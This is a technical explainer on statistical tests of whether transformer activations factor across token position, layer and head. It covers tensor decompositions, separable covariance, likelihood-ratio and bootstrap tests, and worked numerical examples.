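# Testing whether neural activations factor across token position, layer and head

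## What it means for activations to factor across position, layer and head

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from input to output. In a language model, each activation can be located by its token position, its layer and its head, which is a component within the layer. Activations factor across position, layer and head if each of the three can be described separately, with one set of numbers for the positions, another for the layers and another for the heads. Many methods in interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, describe activations this way.

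Whether real activations factor across position, layer and head is an empirical question. Statisticians have been testing for one form of factoring since the mid-2000s, in data such as speech recordings and brain signals. But "factor" can refer to at least four different assumptions, and data can satisfy one of them exactly while violating another.

### The transformer and its activation array

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns a weight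 to that token and to every earlier one, then adds up vectors computed from those tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

Each part of a layer adds its result to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. It also shows that heads contribute independently. The usual formula joins the head outputs end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results.

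Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, which covers open models up to April 2026, finds them structurally similar to GPT-2 from 2019. However, DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with "hyper-connections", which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones (four, according to Raschka). Activations in these models therefore have an additional axis. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

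The activation array holds the numbers recorded for one input, arranged by axes such as position, layer, head and feature, where a feature is one coordinate of the activation vector. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. For a text of 128 tokens, the head outputs alone form an array of 128 × 12 × 12 × 64 entries, or about 1.2 million. The network is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the choice of text. An analyst records one array for each of many texts, then studies the average of each entry and the covariance of each pair of entries, meaning how far the two rise and fall together from text to text.

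Describing each axis separately takes far fewer numbers. The covariance matrix of those 1.2 million entries has about 700 billion distinct numbers, too many to estimate from any realistic sample of texts. Separate covariance matrices for positions, layers, heads and features would need about 10,500 in total. Separate descriptions are also easier to understand, because a person can look at a curve over positions or a profile over layers but can't visualize a million-dimensional cloud of points.

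An attention head's action on a single text factors into separate operations on positions and features. Elhage and colleagues write this action in three steps. The head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix Wᵥ, mixes the results across tokens according to its attention pattern P (a table of weights), and multiplies each mixture by another matrix Wₒ. Because P acts only on positions and WₒWᵥ acts only on features, the whole operation is the Kronecker product P ⊗ WₒWᵥ, the matrix obtained by multiplying every entry of P by the whole of WₒWᵥ. But the head computes P from the activations themselves, so P differs from text to text, and the factorization doesn't guarantee anything about how activations vary across texts.

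### Four assumptions

Xᵢⱼ is the activation at position i and layer j, k is another position, and l is another layer. The same formulas apply to any pair of axes.

The simplest assumption concerns only averages. Under an additive decomposition, the mean activation is a sum of one term per axis:

E[Xᵢⱼ] = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ

If position and layer contribute additively, the average difference between two layers is the same at every position, so E[Xᵢⱼ] − E[Xₖⱼ] − E[Xᵢₗ] + E[Xₖₗ] is zero for every choice of positions and layers. A nonzero value indicates an interaction between position and layer. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use a decomposition of this form, with position and text as the two axes. They write each activation vector as the sum of a global mean, a position term, a context term and a residual, and note the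 similarity to two-way analysis of variance. The four parts always sum to the activation because the residual is defined as whatever the other three leave out. An analyst assumes additivity only when interpreting the position and context terms and setting the residual aside.

The additivity of the residual stream does not imply that activations factor. The stream is a sum of layer outputs, but the output of layer j at position i can depend on i and j in any way. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector at one layer changes the outputs of later layers nonlinearly, so the sum gives no simple rule for the effect of an intervention.

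An outer-product decomposition replaces the sum of terms with products. With m as the index of a third axis, such as head, it has the form

Xᵢⱼₘ = Σᵣ λᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₘᵣ,  r = 1, …, R

Each component r has one pattern over positions, one over layers and one over heads, and its contribution to an entry is the product of the three values times a strength λᵣ. This is the CP decomposition, also called PARAFAC. Every finite array has one if the number of components, R, is large enough, so the assumption is restrictive only when R is small. Neuroscientists call the method tensor component analysis and apply it to arrays of neurons × time × trials. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, a study of premotor cortex, describes how it reduces N × T × K data points to R(N + T + K) values. With 100 neurons, 200 time steps, 500 trials and ten components, ten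 million numbers become 8,000. Crosscoders use a looser version of this factorization, in which a feature has one strength shared across layers but a separate learned direction for each layer.

The Tucker decomposition is more permissive than CP. It also has a set of patterns for each axis, but any position pattern can combine with any layer pattern and any head pattern, and a small core array G holds the strength of every combination:

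Xᵢⱼₘ = Σₚᵣₛ Gₚᵣₛ aᵢₚ bⱼᵣ cₘₛ

CP is the special case in which G is zero off its diagonal. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), a survey, recommends Tucker for arrays whose axes have distinct meanings, such as layers and heads, and CP where the components themselves should carry meaning, because of a difference in uniqueness. An analyst can rotate the patterns of a Tucker decomposition, undo the rotation in the core, and get exactly the same array from different patterns and a different core. An exact CP decomposition of an array with three or more axes is unique, apart from rescaling and reordering, when its patterns are sufficiently varied. With only two axes, the array is a matrix and its components can rotate freely, so the decomposition is not unique for any R above one. But finding the smallest adequate R for CP is computationally intractable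 in general, and for a given R a best approximation may not exist.

A separable covariance is an assumption about how entries vary together:

Cov(Xᵢⱼ, Xₖₗ) = Aᵢₖ Bⱼₗ

Here A is a covariance matrix for positions and B is one for layers. If the analyst lists the entries of X row by row, the full covariance matrix is the Kronecker product A ⊗ B. Suppose there are two positions and A has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then A ⊗ B consists of four blocks, with B in the two diagonal blocks and 0.5 × B in the other two. Within any layer, the correlation between positions i and k is Aᵢₖ/√(AᵢᵢAₖₖ), which does not depend on the layer. So if positions 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.5 in the first layer, they must have a correlation of 0.5 in the last. *Testing Covariance Separability in High Dimensions* (Masak, Mayrhofer and Radojičić, 2026) states the general restriction that one axis can change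 the dependence along the other only by a scalar factor.

The best-known method of this type in work on language models is K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). Researchers use it to compute influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change without a given training example. This requires inverting a curvature matrix that is far too large to invert directly. For a linear layer with input activation u and output gradient δ, K-FAC replaces the layer's block of that matrix with A ⊗ S, where A = E[uuᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ] (*Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, 2026). The block's inverse is then A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, which takes two small inversions. The factored object here is a gradient, and the axes are the layer's inputs and outputs rather than positions and heads, but the assumption has the same form. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*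 (2025) identifies the two approximations behind K-FAC, which are that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated and that activations within a layer are independent of the gradients.

The last assumption is statistical independence along an axis. If xᵢ is everything recorded at position i, then

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

and knowing the activations at one position tells an analyst nothing about those at another. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, rest on an assumption of this kind. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard training objective amounts to treating the feature strengths at different positions as independent draws from one distribution.

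### How the assumptions come apart

Additivity is mostly unrelated to the other three, because adding a fixed array to X can change its mean arbitrarily without changing any covariance.

The relation between outer products and separable covariance is more delicate. Take a single outer product X = abᵀ, where a is a random vector over positions, b a random vector over layers, and the two are independent with mean zero. Then

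Cov(aᵢbⱼ, aₖbₗ) = E[aᵢaₖ bⱼbₗ] = E[aᵢaₖ] E[bⱼbₗ] = Aᵢₖ Bⱼₗ

and the covariance is separable. This is also the derivation of K-FAC, because the gradient of a linear layer's weights at one token is the outer product δuᵀ. The mean matters: if neither a nor b has mean zero, extra terms appear and separability generally fails.

Now suppose two outer products contribute, with independent random strengths s₁ and s₂ of mean zero. The first is active only at position 1 in layer 1, and the second only at position 2 in layer 2. Then X₁₁ = s₁, X₂₂ = s₂, and every other entry is always zero. An outer-product decomposition with R = 2 describes this array exactly, but its covariance is not separable. Since both strengths vary, a separable covariance would require A₁₁B₁₁ > 0 and A₂₂B₂₂ > 0. A₁₁ and B₂₂ would then be positive, so X₁₂ would have positive variance A₁₁B₂₂, which contradicts X₁₂ always being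 zero.

Lynch and Chen (2017), in *A test of weak separability for multi-way functional data*, call data weakly separable if there is a set of orthogonal patterns for each axis such that the strengths of all the pattern combinations are uncorrelated. The variances of those strengths can be arranged in a table with one row per position pattern and one column per layer pattern. The covariance is fully separable only if this table has rank 1, meaning that every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. An outer-product decomposition with R orthogonal components and uncorrelated strengths fills only R cells, no two in the same row or column, so its table has rank R and its covariance is fully separable exactly when R = 1.

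Influence functions offer a practical example of the difference between weak and full separability. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, keeps the Kronecker-structured directions but estimates the variance along each one individually. In Lynch and Chen's terms, this is a move from full to weak separability. Whether it helps seems to depend on the task. *Better Training Data Attribution* reports better influence estimates with EK-FAC. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models with and without chosen material to see whether influence scores recover it. They saw no clear improvement in attribution with EK-FAC and used plain K-FAC.

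Independence along an axis neither implies the other kinds of factoring nor follows from them. If positions are independent and share one distribution, the covariance is separable, with A equal to the identity matrix, but it is not separable if the positions' covariance matrices over layers differ by more than a scale factor. The product abᵀ has a separable covariance, but its positions are dependent because they all share the same b.

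The table below compares these cases. We assume that all random quantities have mean zero and are independent of one another, and that the arrays are large.

| Array | Additive mean | Few outer products | Separable covariance | Independent positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abᵀ | yes | yes, one | yes | no |
| s₁ at entry (1,1), s₂ at entry (2,2), zero elsewhere | yes | yes, two | no | yes |
| random position effect uᵢ plus random layer effect vⱼ | yes | yes, two | no | no |
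| equal-variance noise in every entry | yes | no | yes | yes |
| the same noise plus a fixed pattern with interaction | no | no | yes | yes |

The third row may be the most surprising. Every array in it is the sum of a position term and a layer term, with no interaction. Its covariance is Uᵢₖ + Vⱼₗ, where U and V are the covariance matrices of the two effects, but separability requires a product.

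So a test has to match the method's assumption. If a separability test rejects, an analyst using tensor component analysis has no reason yet to abandon the components. A more relevant check, used in the premotor cortex study, is to hide a random quarter of the entries, fit the components to the rest, and measure how well they predict the hidden entries. For K-FAC, however, a failure of separability in the gradients bears directly on the approximation.

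### Testing an assumption

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement about the process that generated the data. For separability, the null is that the covariance equals A ⊗ B for some A and B, and the alternative is that no such pair exists. The analyst computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from the null, such as the distance between the observed covariance and the nearest separable one. Sampling noise keeps this distance above zero even when the null is true, so the analyst needs to know how large it tends to be in that case. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. If it falls below a threshold, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null. The p-value is not the probability that the null is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland,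 Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to this and other common misreadings.

A test's size is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. For example, a test might reject the null that a coin is fair if 20 tosses give at most 5 or at least 15 heads. Its size is about 4%. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the test's power is about 13%. With 200 tosses and cutoffs that keep the size about the same, the power rises to nearly 80%.

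This is why failure to reject does not prove the null. Twenty tosses of the biased coin will usually produce no rejection, even though the coin is biased. Similarly, a separability test on a few dozen texts may fail to reject because there is too little data to detect a departure from separability.

With activations, the opposite problem is at least as likely, because a researcher can run a language model on as many texts as the budget allows. Given enough texts, a test with good power will reject over departures far too small to affect any interpretation. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* repeats the American Statistical Association's warning that statistical significance is not practical importance, and recommends reporting effect sizes with their uncertainty. A rejection is also evidence against the null model as a whole, including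 assumptions the analyst did not mean to test. Masak and colleagues found that a test calibrated on Gaussian data can reject too often when the real data have heavier tails, even if the covariance is separable.

### Faithful decompositions

None of these tests shows directly whether a decomposition is faithful, meaning that it reflects structure in the network and not structure the method imposed. A good fit is weak evidence, because many methods return tidy results on anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations still predicted the reviews' sentiment with nontrivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment.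 The paper recommends applying the same method to a randomized copy of the network and counting only results that exceed that baseline.

Even the choice of axes can be unfaithful to how the model computes. Heads are the usual unit of analysis for attention, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives examples of single behaviours that a layer carries out across several heads, such as passing on information from the previous token. A decomposition with one term per head could fit such a layer well and still split each behaviour into terms that mean little on their own.

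## Likelihood-ratio tests of a separable covariance

The likelihood-ratio test for a separable covariance fits two Gaussian models to the same data, one with a covariance of the form A ⊗ B and one with an unrestricted covariance, and measures how much better the second fits. Lu and Zimmerman (2005), in *The likelihood ratio test for a separable covariance matrix*, derived the test and tabulated its null distribution. Mitchell, Genton and Gumpertz (2006), in *A likelihood ratio test for separability of covariances*, proposed it for studies that measure several variables at several times on many subjects. With a language model, the subjects are texts. Both Gaussian models leave the mean of every entry free, so an interaction in the average activations does not affect the test.

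### Fitting the separable model

Suppose each of N texts gives an array X with p rows, one per position, and q columns, one per layer. Under the matrix normal model, X is Gaussian with mean M, covariance A between rows and covariance B between columns. Its density is

f(X) = (2π)^(−pq/2) |A|^(−q/2) |B|^(−p/2) exp{−½ tr[A⁻¹(X − M)B⁻¹(X − M)ᵀ]}

where |A| is the determinant of A and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the ordinary multivariate Gaussian density with A ⊗ B as the covariance matrix. The exponents q and p appear because |A ⊗ B| = |A|^q |B|^p.

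The best estimate of M is the average array. If Rₙ is the deviation of text n from that average, the log-likelihood of the whole sample is, apart from a constant,

ℓ(A, B) = −(N/2)(q log|A| + p log|B|) − ½ Σₙ tr(A⁻¹ Rₙ B⁻¹ Rₙᵀ)

No closed formula gives the A and B that maximize this together. But if one of them is held fixed, the best value of the other is simple:

A = (1/Nq) Σₙ Rₙ B⁻¹ Rₙᵀ

B = (1/Np) Σₙ Rₙᵀ A⁻¹ Rₙ

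The first equation is an ordinary covariance estimate computed from decorrelated columns. If B were known, multiplying Rₙ by B^(−1/2) would turn its q correlated columns into q uncorrelated ones, each with covariance A. The N texts would then give Nq columns to average over. The second equation does the same for rows.

Dutilleul's "flip-flop" algorithm of 1999 alternates between the two. Constantinou, Kokoszka and Reimherr (2015), in *Testing separability of space—time functional processes*, lay out the steps:

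1. Set A to the identity matrix.
2. Compute B from the second equation.
3. Compute A from the first equation, using the new B.
4. Rescale A so that its trace is p.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the matrices stop changing.

Step 4 is there because doubling A and halving B leaves A ⊗ B unchanged, so the data can't determine the scale of either factor. Each update exactly maximizes the likelihood over one factor, so the likelihood never falls.

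The separable fit needs very little data. According to Masak and colleagues, when the mean is known, the fit is unique if N is at least ⌊p/q + q/p⌋ + 2, which is four texts for an array of 12 layers by 12 heads.

### The test statistic

In the unrestricted model, the estimated covariance is simply S, the sample covariance matrix of all pq entries (with N as the divisor). Twice the log of the ratio of the two maximized likelihoods is

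T = N (q log|Â| + p log|B̂| − log|S|)

where the hats mark the fitted factors. The trace terms have dropped out because they equal Npq in both models.

A second form of T shows better what the test measures. Replace each deviation Rₙ with Â^(−1/2) Rₙ B̂^(−1/2). This step, separable whitening, removes whatever the separable fit can explain. The covariance of the whitened entries, the core covariance, is the identity matrix exactly when S is separable. Let λ₁, …, λ_pq be its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. Its log-determinant is log|S| − q log|Â| − p log|B̂|, so T = −N Σⱼ log λⱼ. Multiplying the first flip-flop equation by Â⁻¹ and taking traces also shows that the eigenvalues add up to pq. Their average is therefore one, and adding Σⱼ(λⱼ − 1) changes nothing:

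T = N Σⱼ (λⱼ − log λⱼ − 1)

Each term is zero when λⱼ = 1 and positive otherwise. Directions with too little variance add much more to the sum than directions with too much. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.1 contributes 1.40, while an eigenvalue of 1.9, which is equally far from 1, contributes 0.26.

If the covariance is separable and N is large, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of parameters that the unrestricted model has and the separable one lacks. An unrestricted covariance has pq(pq + 1)/2 parameters. A separable one has p(p + 1)/2 + q(q + 1)/2 − 1, with one subtracted for the arbitrary scale. The difference is

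pq(pq + 1)/2 − p(p + 1)/2 − q(q + 1)/2 + 1

The chi-square limit has 78 − 10 − 6 + 1 = 63 degrees of freedom for a 4 × 3 array and 10,285 for 12 layers by 12 heads. Constantinou and colleagues prove this limit, which they say Lu and Zimmerman stated without proof.

### An example with two positions and two features

Suppose an analyst records two features at two positions in 50 texts. The four entries are independent and have these variances:

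| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Position 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let S equal the true covariance. Starting from A = I, the flip-flop algorithm gives B₁₁ = (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6 and B₂₂ = (0.1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.6, with zeros off the diagonal. Updating A gives A₁₁ = ½(1.1/0.6 + 0.1/0.6) = 1 and likewise A₂₂ = 1, so A is the identity again. The algorithm therefore stops after one round, and the fitted covariance is 0.6 times the identity.

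Dividing the variances by 0.6 gives the whitened eigenvalues, 1.83 (twice) and 0.17 (twice). Each large one contributes 0.227 and each small one 0.958, so T = 50 × 2.371, or about 119. The test has 10 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, so the 5% cutoff is 11.07. Across real samples of 50 texts, T would have a standard deviation of about 17, so the test would almost always reject separability.

Examining one axis at a time would not reveal the departure from separability here. The two positions look identical, since each has one entry with variance 1.1 and one with variance 0.1, and so do the two features. No two entries are correlated. The departure shows only when position and feature are considered together, because feature 1 has 11 times the variance of feature 2 at position 1 and one-eleventh of it at position 2. The fitting procedure would not reveal the departure either. Masak and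 colleagues explain that when separability fails, the flip-flop still converges, to the matrix normal distribution closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are).

A rejection doesn't show which kind of departure caused it. In the example, the correlations factor trivially and only the variances don't. *Likelihood-Based Inference with Separable Correlation Matrices* (Ekvall, 2018) develops a model for this situation, in which the correlations are separable and each entry has its own unconstrained variance. Ekvall applied it to oxygen levels in the Mississippi River, measured in 16 areas and three seasons over 21 years. A test against this looser model rejected separable covariance with a p-value below 0.0001. One of the unusually large variances belonged to a deep, slow-flowing site in the fall, when flow is generally lowest.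 In a language model, a single head with unusually variable output at the first token would break separability in the same way.

T also depends on sample size. If the variances in the example were 0.65 and 0.55 instead of 1.1 and 0.1, the departure from separability would add only about 0.7 to T with 50 texts, too little to distinguish from noise, but about 139 with 10,000 texts. The eigenvalues would be 1.08 and 0.92 in both cases, so they can serve as the effect size.

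### Three or more axes

Activation arrays usually have more than two axes. The array normal model extends the matrix normal to such arrays with one covariance factor per axis, so the covariance across positions, layers and heads is A ⊗ B ⊗ H. Gerard and Hoff (2014), in *A higher-order LQ decomposition for separable covariance models*, fit it with an algorithm that is the same as the flip-flop when there are two axes. The algorithm cycles over the axes, and each step whitens the data along all axes but one and re-estimates the factor for the remaining axis.

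Gerard and Hoff scale every factor to have determinant one and collect the overall scale in a single variance σ². The maximized likelihood then depends on the data only through the estimate of σ², and a test of one model against a larger one that contains it takes a short form:

T = N P log(σ̂₀² / σ̂₁²)

P is the number of entries in the array, and σ̂₀² and σ̂₁² are the estimates under the smaller and the larger model. In the 2 × 2 example the estimates are 0.6 and 0.332, and 50 × 4 × log(0.6/0.332) is again about 119.

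The larger model need not be completely unrestricted. An analyst can merge two axes, give the merged axis an unrestricted covariance, and leave the third axis separate. Comparing this model with A ⊗ B ⊗ H tests whether that one pair of axes factors. For four positions, three layers and two heads, the possible comparisons are:

| Covariance model | Parameters | Degrees of freedom against A ⊗ B ⊗ H |
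|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B ⊗ H | 17 | – |
| positions and layers merged | 80 | 63 |
| positions and heads merged | 41 | 24 |
| layers and heads merged | 30 | 13 |
| unrestricted | 300 | 283 |

If only the first pairwise test rejects, position and layer probably interact. But each pairwise test assumes that the third axis factors from the other two. If all three axes interact, even the larger model is wrong, and the pattern of rejections is hard to interpret.

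Pairwise tests need less data because the third axis supplies extra replicates. With positions and layers merged, the array is effectively 12 × 2. When the mean is known, eight texts are enough to fit the separable model under the condition from Masak and colleagues, while the unrestricted model needs 24.

The same framework covers restrictions on a single axis. For example, if the covariance is separable, requiring A to be diagonal gives a test of whether positions are uncorrelated. For Gaussian data, uncorrelated positions are independent, so this is also a test of independence.

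### Sample size and the chi-square approximation

T is undefined when there are too few texts. The sample covariance S has pq rows, but N deviations from an estimated mean span at most N − 1 dimensions. If N ≤ pq, at least one eigenvalue of S is zero, so log|S| is minus infinity and T is infinite whether or not the null is true. The analyst therefore needs more than pq texts, or at least pq if the mean is known. With 12 layers and 12 heads and an estimated mean, the test needs at least 145 texts. Including the 64 features of each GPT-2 head raises the minimum to 9,217, and also including 128 positions raises it to about 1.2 million.

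One way around this limit is to shrink the array first, as Constantinou and colleagues do by replacing each axis with a few principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. The test result can then depend on how many components the analyst keeps. For daily wind speeds at 11 Irish weather stations over 216 months, with monthly averages removed, their likelihood-ratio test gave a p-value of 0.055 with two components per axis, 0.44 with three, and less than 10⁻²³ with four. They suggest that most of the variation was separable and that the non-separable part appeared only in the smaller components.

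Even when T exists, the chi-square approximation can be poor. In a finite sample, the eigenvalues of S spread out around their true values, and those that are too small inflate T through the −log λ term. Constantinou and colleagues simulated separable datasets of 100 observations and reduced each observation to a 4 × 4 array, which left more than six observations per entry. The chi-square test still rejected separability 13.6% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Ekvall simulated 16 × 3 arrays and tested separable correlation against an unrestricted covariance. With N close to 48, the number of entries, the chi-square test rejected a true null in all 200 trials.

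The exact null distribution doesn't depend on the unknown factors. If the covariance is separable, the data have the form X = M + A^(1/2) Z B^(1/2), where the entries of Z are independent standard normals. Fitting X instead of Z adds q log|A| + p log|B| both to the sum of the first two terms of T and to log|S|, which T subtracts, so T doesn't depend on M, A or B. An analyst can therefore simulate the null distribution by drawing N arrays of standard normal numbers and computing T, thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the simulated values is the correct cutoff for any Gaussian dataset with the same N, p and q. *Testing for separability of space–time covariances* (Mitchell, Genton and Gumpertz, 2005) gives this procedure, which is a special case of the parametric bootstrap. With cutoffs from such simulations, the 13.6% that Constantinou and colleagues found fell to 5.2%.

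A cheaper remedy is to multiply the chi-square cutoff by a correction factor. Mitchell and colleagues use the approximate mean of T under the null, divided by the degrees of freedom. That mean is

−N Σⱼ [ψ((N − j)/2) + log(2/N)] − (N/(N − 1)) [p(p + 1)/2 + q(q + 1)/2 + pq − 1],  j = 1, …, pq

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. For 4 × 4 arrays and N = 100, it comes to about 126, compared with 117 degrees of freedom. The factor is 1.08, and the cutoff rises from about 143 to 155. Manceur and Schwinghamer's R package *sEparaTe* (2023) offers modified tests for arrays with two or three axes.

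Correct calibration gives the test the right size but doesn't guarantee high power. Power can be high when there are several samples per entry. Mitchell and colleagues simulated nine locations whose correlations over time decayed at different rates. With 50 samples of 18 entries each, the test detected the difference 96% of the time. Masak and colleagues say that a correctly calibrated test loses power quickly as arrays grow, because S becomes so variable, but they still regard it as the most powerful option for small arrays. Simulations by Constantinou and colleagues don't fully support that view. They compared the calibrated likelihood-ratio test with a test based on the squared distance between S and the separable fit, using one family of non-separable covariances. With 100 samples of 3 × 3 arrays, the distance test detected the departure 89% of the time and the likelihood-ratio test 55%.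 Which test is better probably depends on the kind of departure from separability.

These tests assume that the samples are independent and Gaussian. *A Comparison of Procedures for the Analysis of Multivariate Repeated Measurements* (Lix and Lloyd, 2007) found the test sensitive to violations of its assumptions. Dependence between samples can make it reject a true null far too often. This dependence might arise if an analyst short of texts cut one long document into windows and treated each window as a sample. Mitchell and colleagues tried the equivalent with simulated records of 200 time points at nine locations, cut into pieces of two time points each. The test rejected a true null about 4% of the time when neighbouring time points had a correlation of 0.7, 21% at 0.8, and 88% at 0.9. Longer pieces, and gaps between them, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

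### Texts of unequal length

T also requires arrays of the same shape, whereas texts differ in length. The analyst can truncate every text to the length of the shortest, but this discards data. Simpson (2011), in *An Adjusted Likelihood Ratio Test for Separability in Unbalanced Multivariate Repeated Measures*, uses the full records. Record i has covariance Γᵢ ⊗ Ωᵢ, built only from the times and locations observed in that record. The flip-flop equations no longer apply, so Simpson maximizes the likelihood numerically. He takes the degrees of freedom from the largest record, which has m entries, and multiplies the cutoff by N/(N − m) to correct for small samples.

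The correction helps most when N is small. With 80 records of at most 12 entries, it lowered the rate of false rejections from 17% to 4%. A test that follows its chi-square limit should reject a true null 5% of the time, but with 160 or more records the corrected test never did so in 5,000 simulations, and with 200 neither did the uncorrected test. A rate near zero suggests another problem, perhaps that the numerical search stopped short of the maximum for the unrestricted model, and it reduces the test's power.

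Simpson applied the test to brain scans of 240 people with schizophrenia and 56 controls, with up to seven scans per person and 21 measurements of the width of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. The unrestricted model couldn't be fitted to all 21 locations, so he kept four. T was 699 on 401 degrees of freedom, a clear rejection even after the correction. He attributed the rejection to an interaction between space and time. But his null hypothesis was much narrower than separability, since it also required equal variances everywhere and correlations that decay with distance in a particular way. For one patient's first scan, the unrestricted estimates of the four variances ranged from 1.04 to 2.00 (in units of 0.01), while the null model estimated all four at 1.36. A separable covariance allows variances to differ between locations, so part of the rejection may not be evidence against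 separability. There is also some sign of an interaction, because the ratio of the first location's variance to the fourth's changed between scans, from 1.3 in the first to 2.2 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Simpson, Edwards and colleagues (2010), in *Kronecker product linear exponent AR(1) correlation structures and separability tests*, avoided discarding most of the locations by splitting them into ten pairs and testing each pair separately across all seven scans. In simulations, rejecting separability whenever any pair gave a significant result produced far too many false alarms, so they required at least three significant results out of ten. The scans met that threshold, so the test again rejected separability. When they dropped the assumptions about how correlations decay, they had to require at least six to limit false alarms in simulations. Testing pairs separately can't detect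 a failure of separability that involves only locations in different pairs.

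## Bootstrap tests of separability

A bootstrap test takes its cutoff from simulated or resampled datasets instead of a chi-square table. The simulation described for the likelihood-ratio test can draw standard normal numbers because that test's null distribution does not depend on A and B. Most other comparisons lack this property. For example, Ekvall's model has separable correlations but free variances. Whitening the rows and columns turns every separable covariance into the identity, but it does not preserve the form of Ekvall's model. The null distribution then depends on the unknown correlations, so the analyst has to simulate from estimates of them.

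### Simulating from the fitted model

This procedure is the parametric bootstrap. For a likelihood-ratio test, it has six steps:

1. Fit the null model and the larger model to the data, and compute their likelihood ratio.
2. Treat the estimated mean and covariance of the null model as the truth.
3. Simulate N arrays from that model.
4. Fit both models to the simulated arrays and compute their likelihood ratio.
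5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Reject the null at the 5% level if the observed ratio exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

The p-value is the share of simulated ratios at least as large as the observed one. Step 4 corrects for small samples because the larger model overfits the simulated and real data about equally, so overfitting inflates the cutoff as well as the statistic.

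Ekvall ran simulations using parameters estimated from the Mississippi data. The separable-correlation model has only 30 more parameters than the separable-covariance model, but with 15 samples the chi-square test of one against the other rejected a true null more than 40% of the time. The bootstrap rejected it close to 5% of the time. In the comparison with an unrestricted covariance, the chi-square test rejected every time, while the bootstrap again stayed close to 5%.

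The drawback of bootstrapping is the computing time. For the river data, Ekvall simulated 10,000 datasets, which required 20,000 fits. These took about two minutes with an algorithm written for the model, but would have taken over 15 hours with a general-purpose optimizer.

The parametric bootstrap still assumes a distribution, here a Gaussian, and still requires the same minimum sample size. Ekvall had 21 years of data with 48 entries per year, which was too few years to test separable correlation against an unrestricted covariance.

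### Projecting the gap onto a few directions

Aston, Pigoli and Tavakoli (2017), in *Tests for separability in nonparametric covariance operators of random surfaces*, avoid fitting the unrestricted covariance. They estimate the two factors directly from the deviations Rₙ:

Â = (1/N) Σₙ Rₙ Rₙᵀ / √tr(S)

B̂ = (1/N) Σₙ Rₙᵀ Rₙ / √tr(S)

The numerators are the partial traces of S. Masak and Panaretos (2019), in *Random Surface Covariance Estimation by Shifted Partial Tracing*, describe the operation as cutting each array into slices. To estimate the covariance between positions, the analyst treats each layer's column as an observation of the positions and averages over all columns. Apart from scale, this is a single flip-flop update with the other factor set to the identity, so it needs no matrix inversion or iteration. Under the null, C = A ⊗ B, so the partial traces of C are tr(B)A and tr(A)B,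 and dividing their Kronecker product by tr(C) gives back C.

Next, let uᵣ be the r-th principal direction of Â, with variance λᵣ, and let vₛ be the s-th principal direction of B̂, with variance γₛ. The test compares two variances:

gᵣₛ = √N [(1/N) Σₙ (uᵣᵀ Rₙ vₛ)² − λᵣγₛ]

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the data along the pattern uᵣvₛᵀ, and λᵣγₛ is the variance that the separable model predicts there. The basic statistic G is the sum of gᵣₛ² over the chosen pairs of directions. For Gaussian data and a single pair, gᵣₛ²/σᵣₛ² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, where

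σᵣₛ² = 2λᵣ²γₛ² [tr(Â)² + ‖Â‖² − 2λᵣ tr(Â)] [tr(B̂)² + ‖B̂‖² − 2γₛ tr(B̂)] / [tr(Â)² tr(B̂)²]

and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

The analyst has to choose the directions, which in the accompanying R package, covsep, means setting how many leading directions to use on each axis. A common rule in principal component analysis is to keep enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. Aston and colleagues doubt that this rule suits the test, because the directions come from the separable fit and may not explain that share if separability fails. They suggest using the directions that the sample is large enough to estimate accurately. The analyst can also run the test on several sets of directions and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

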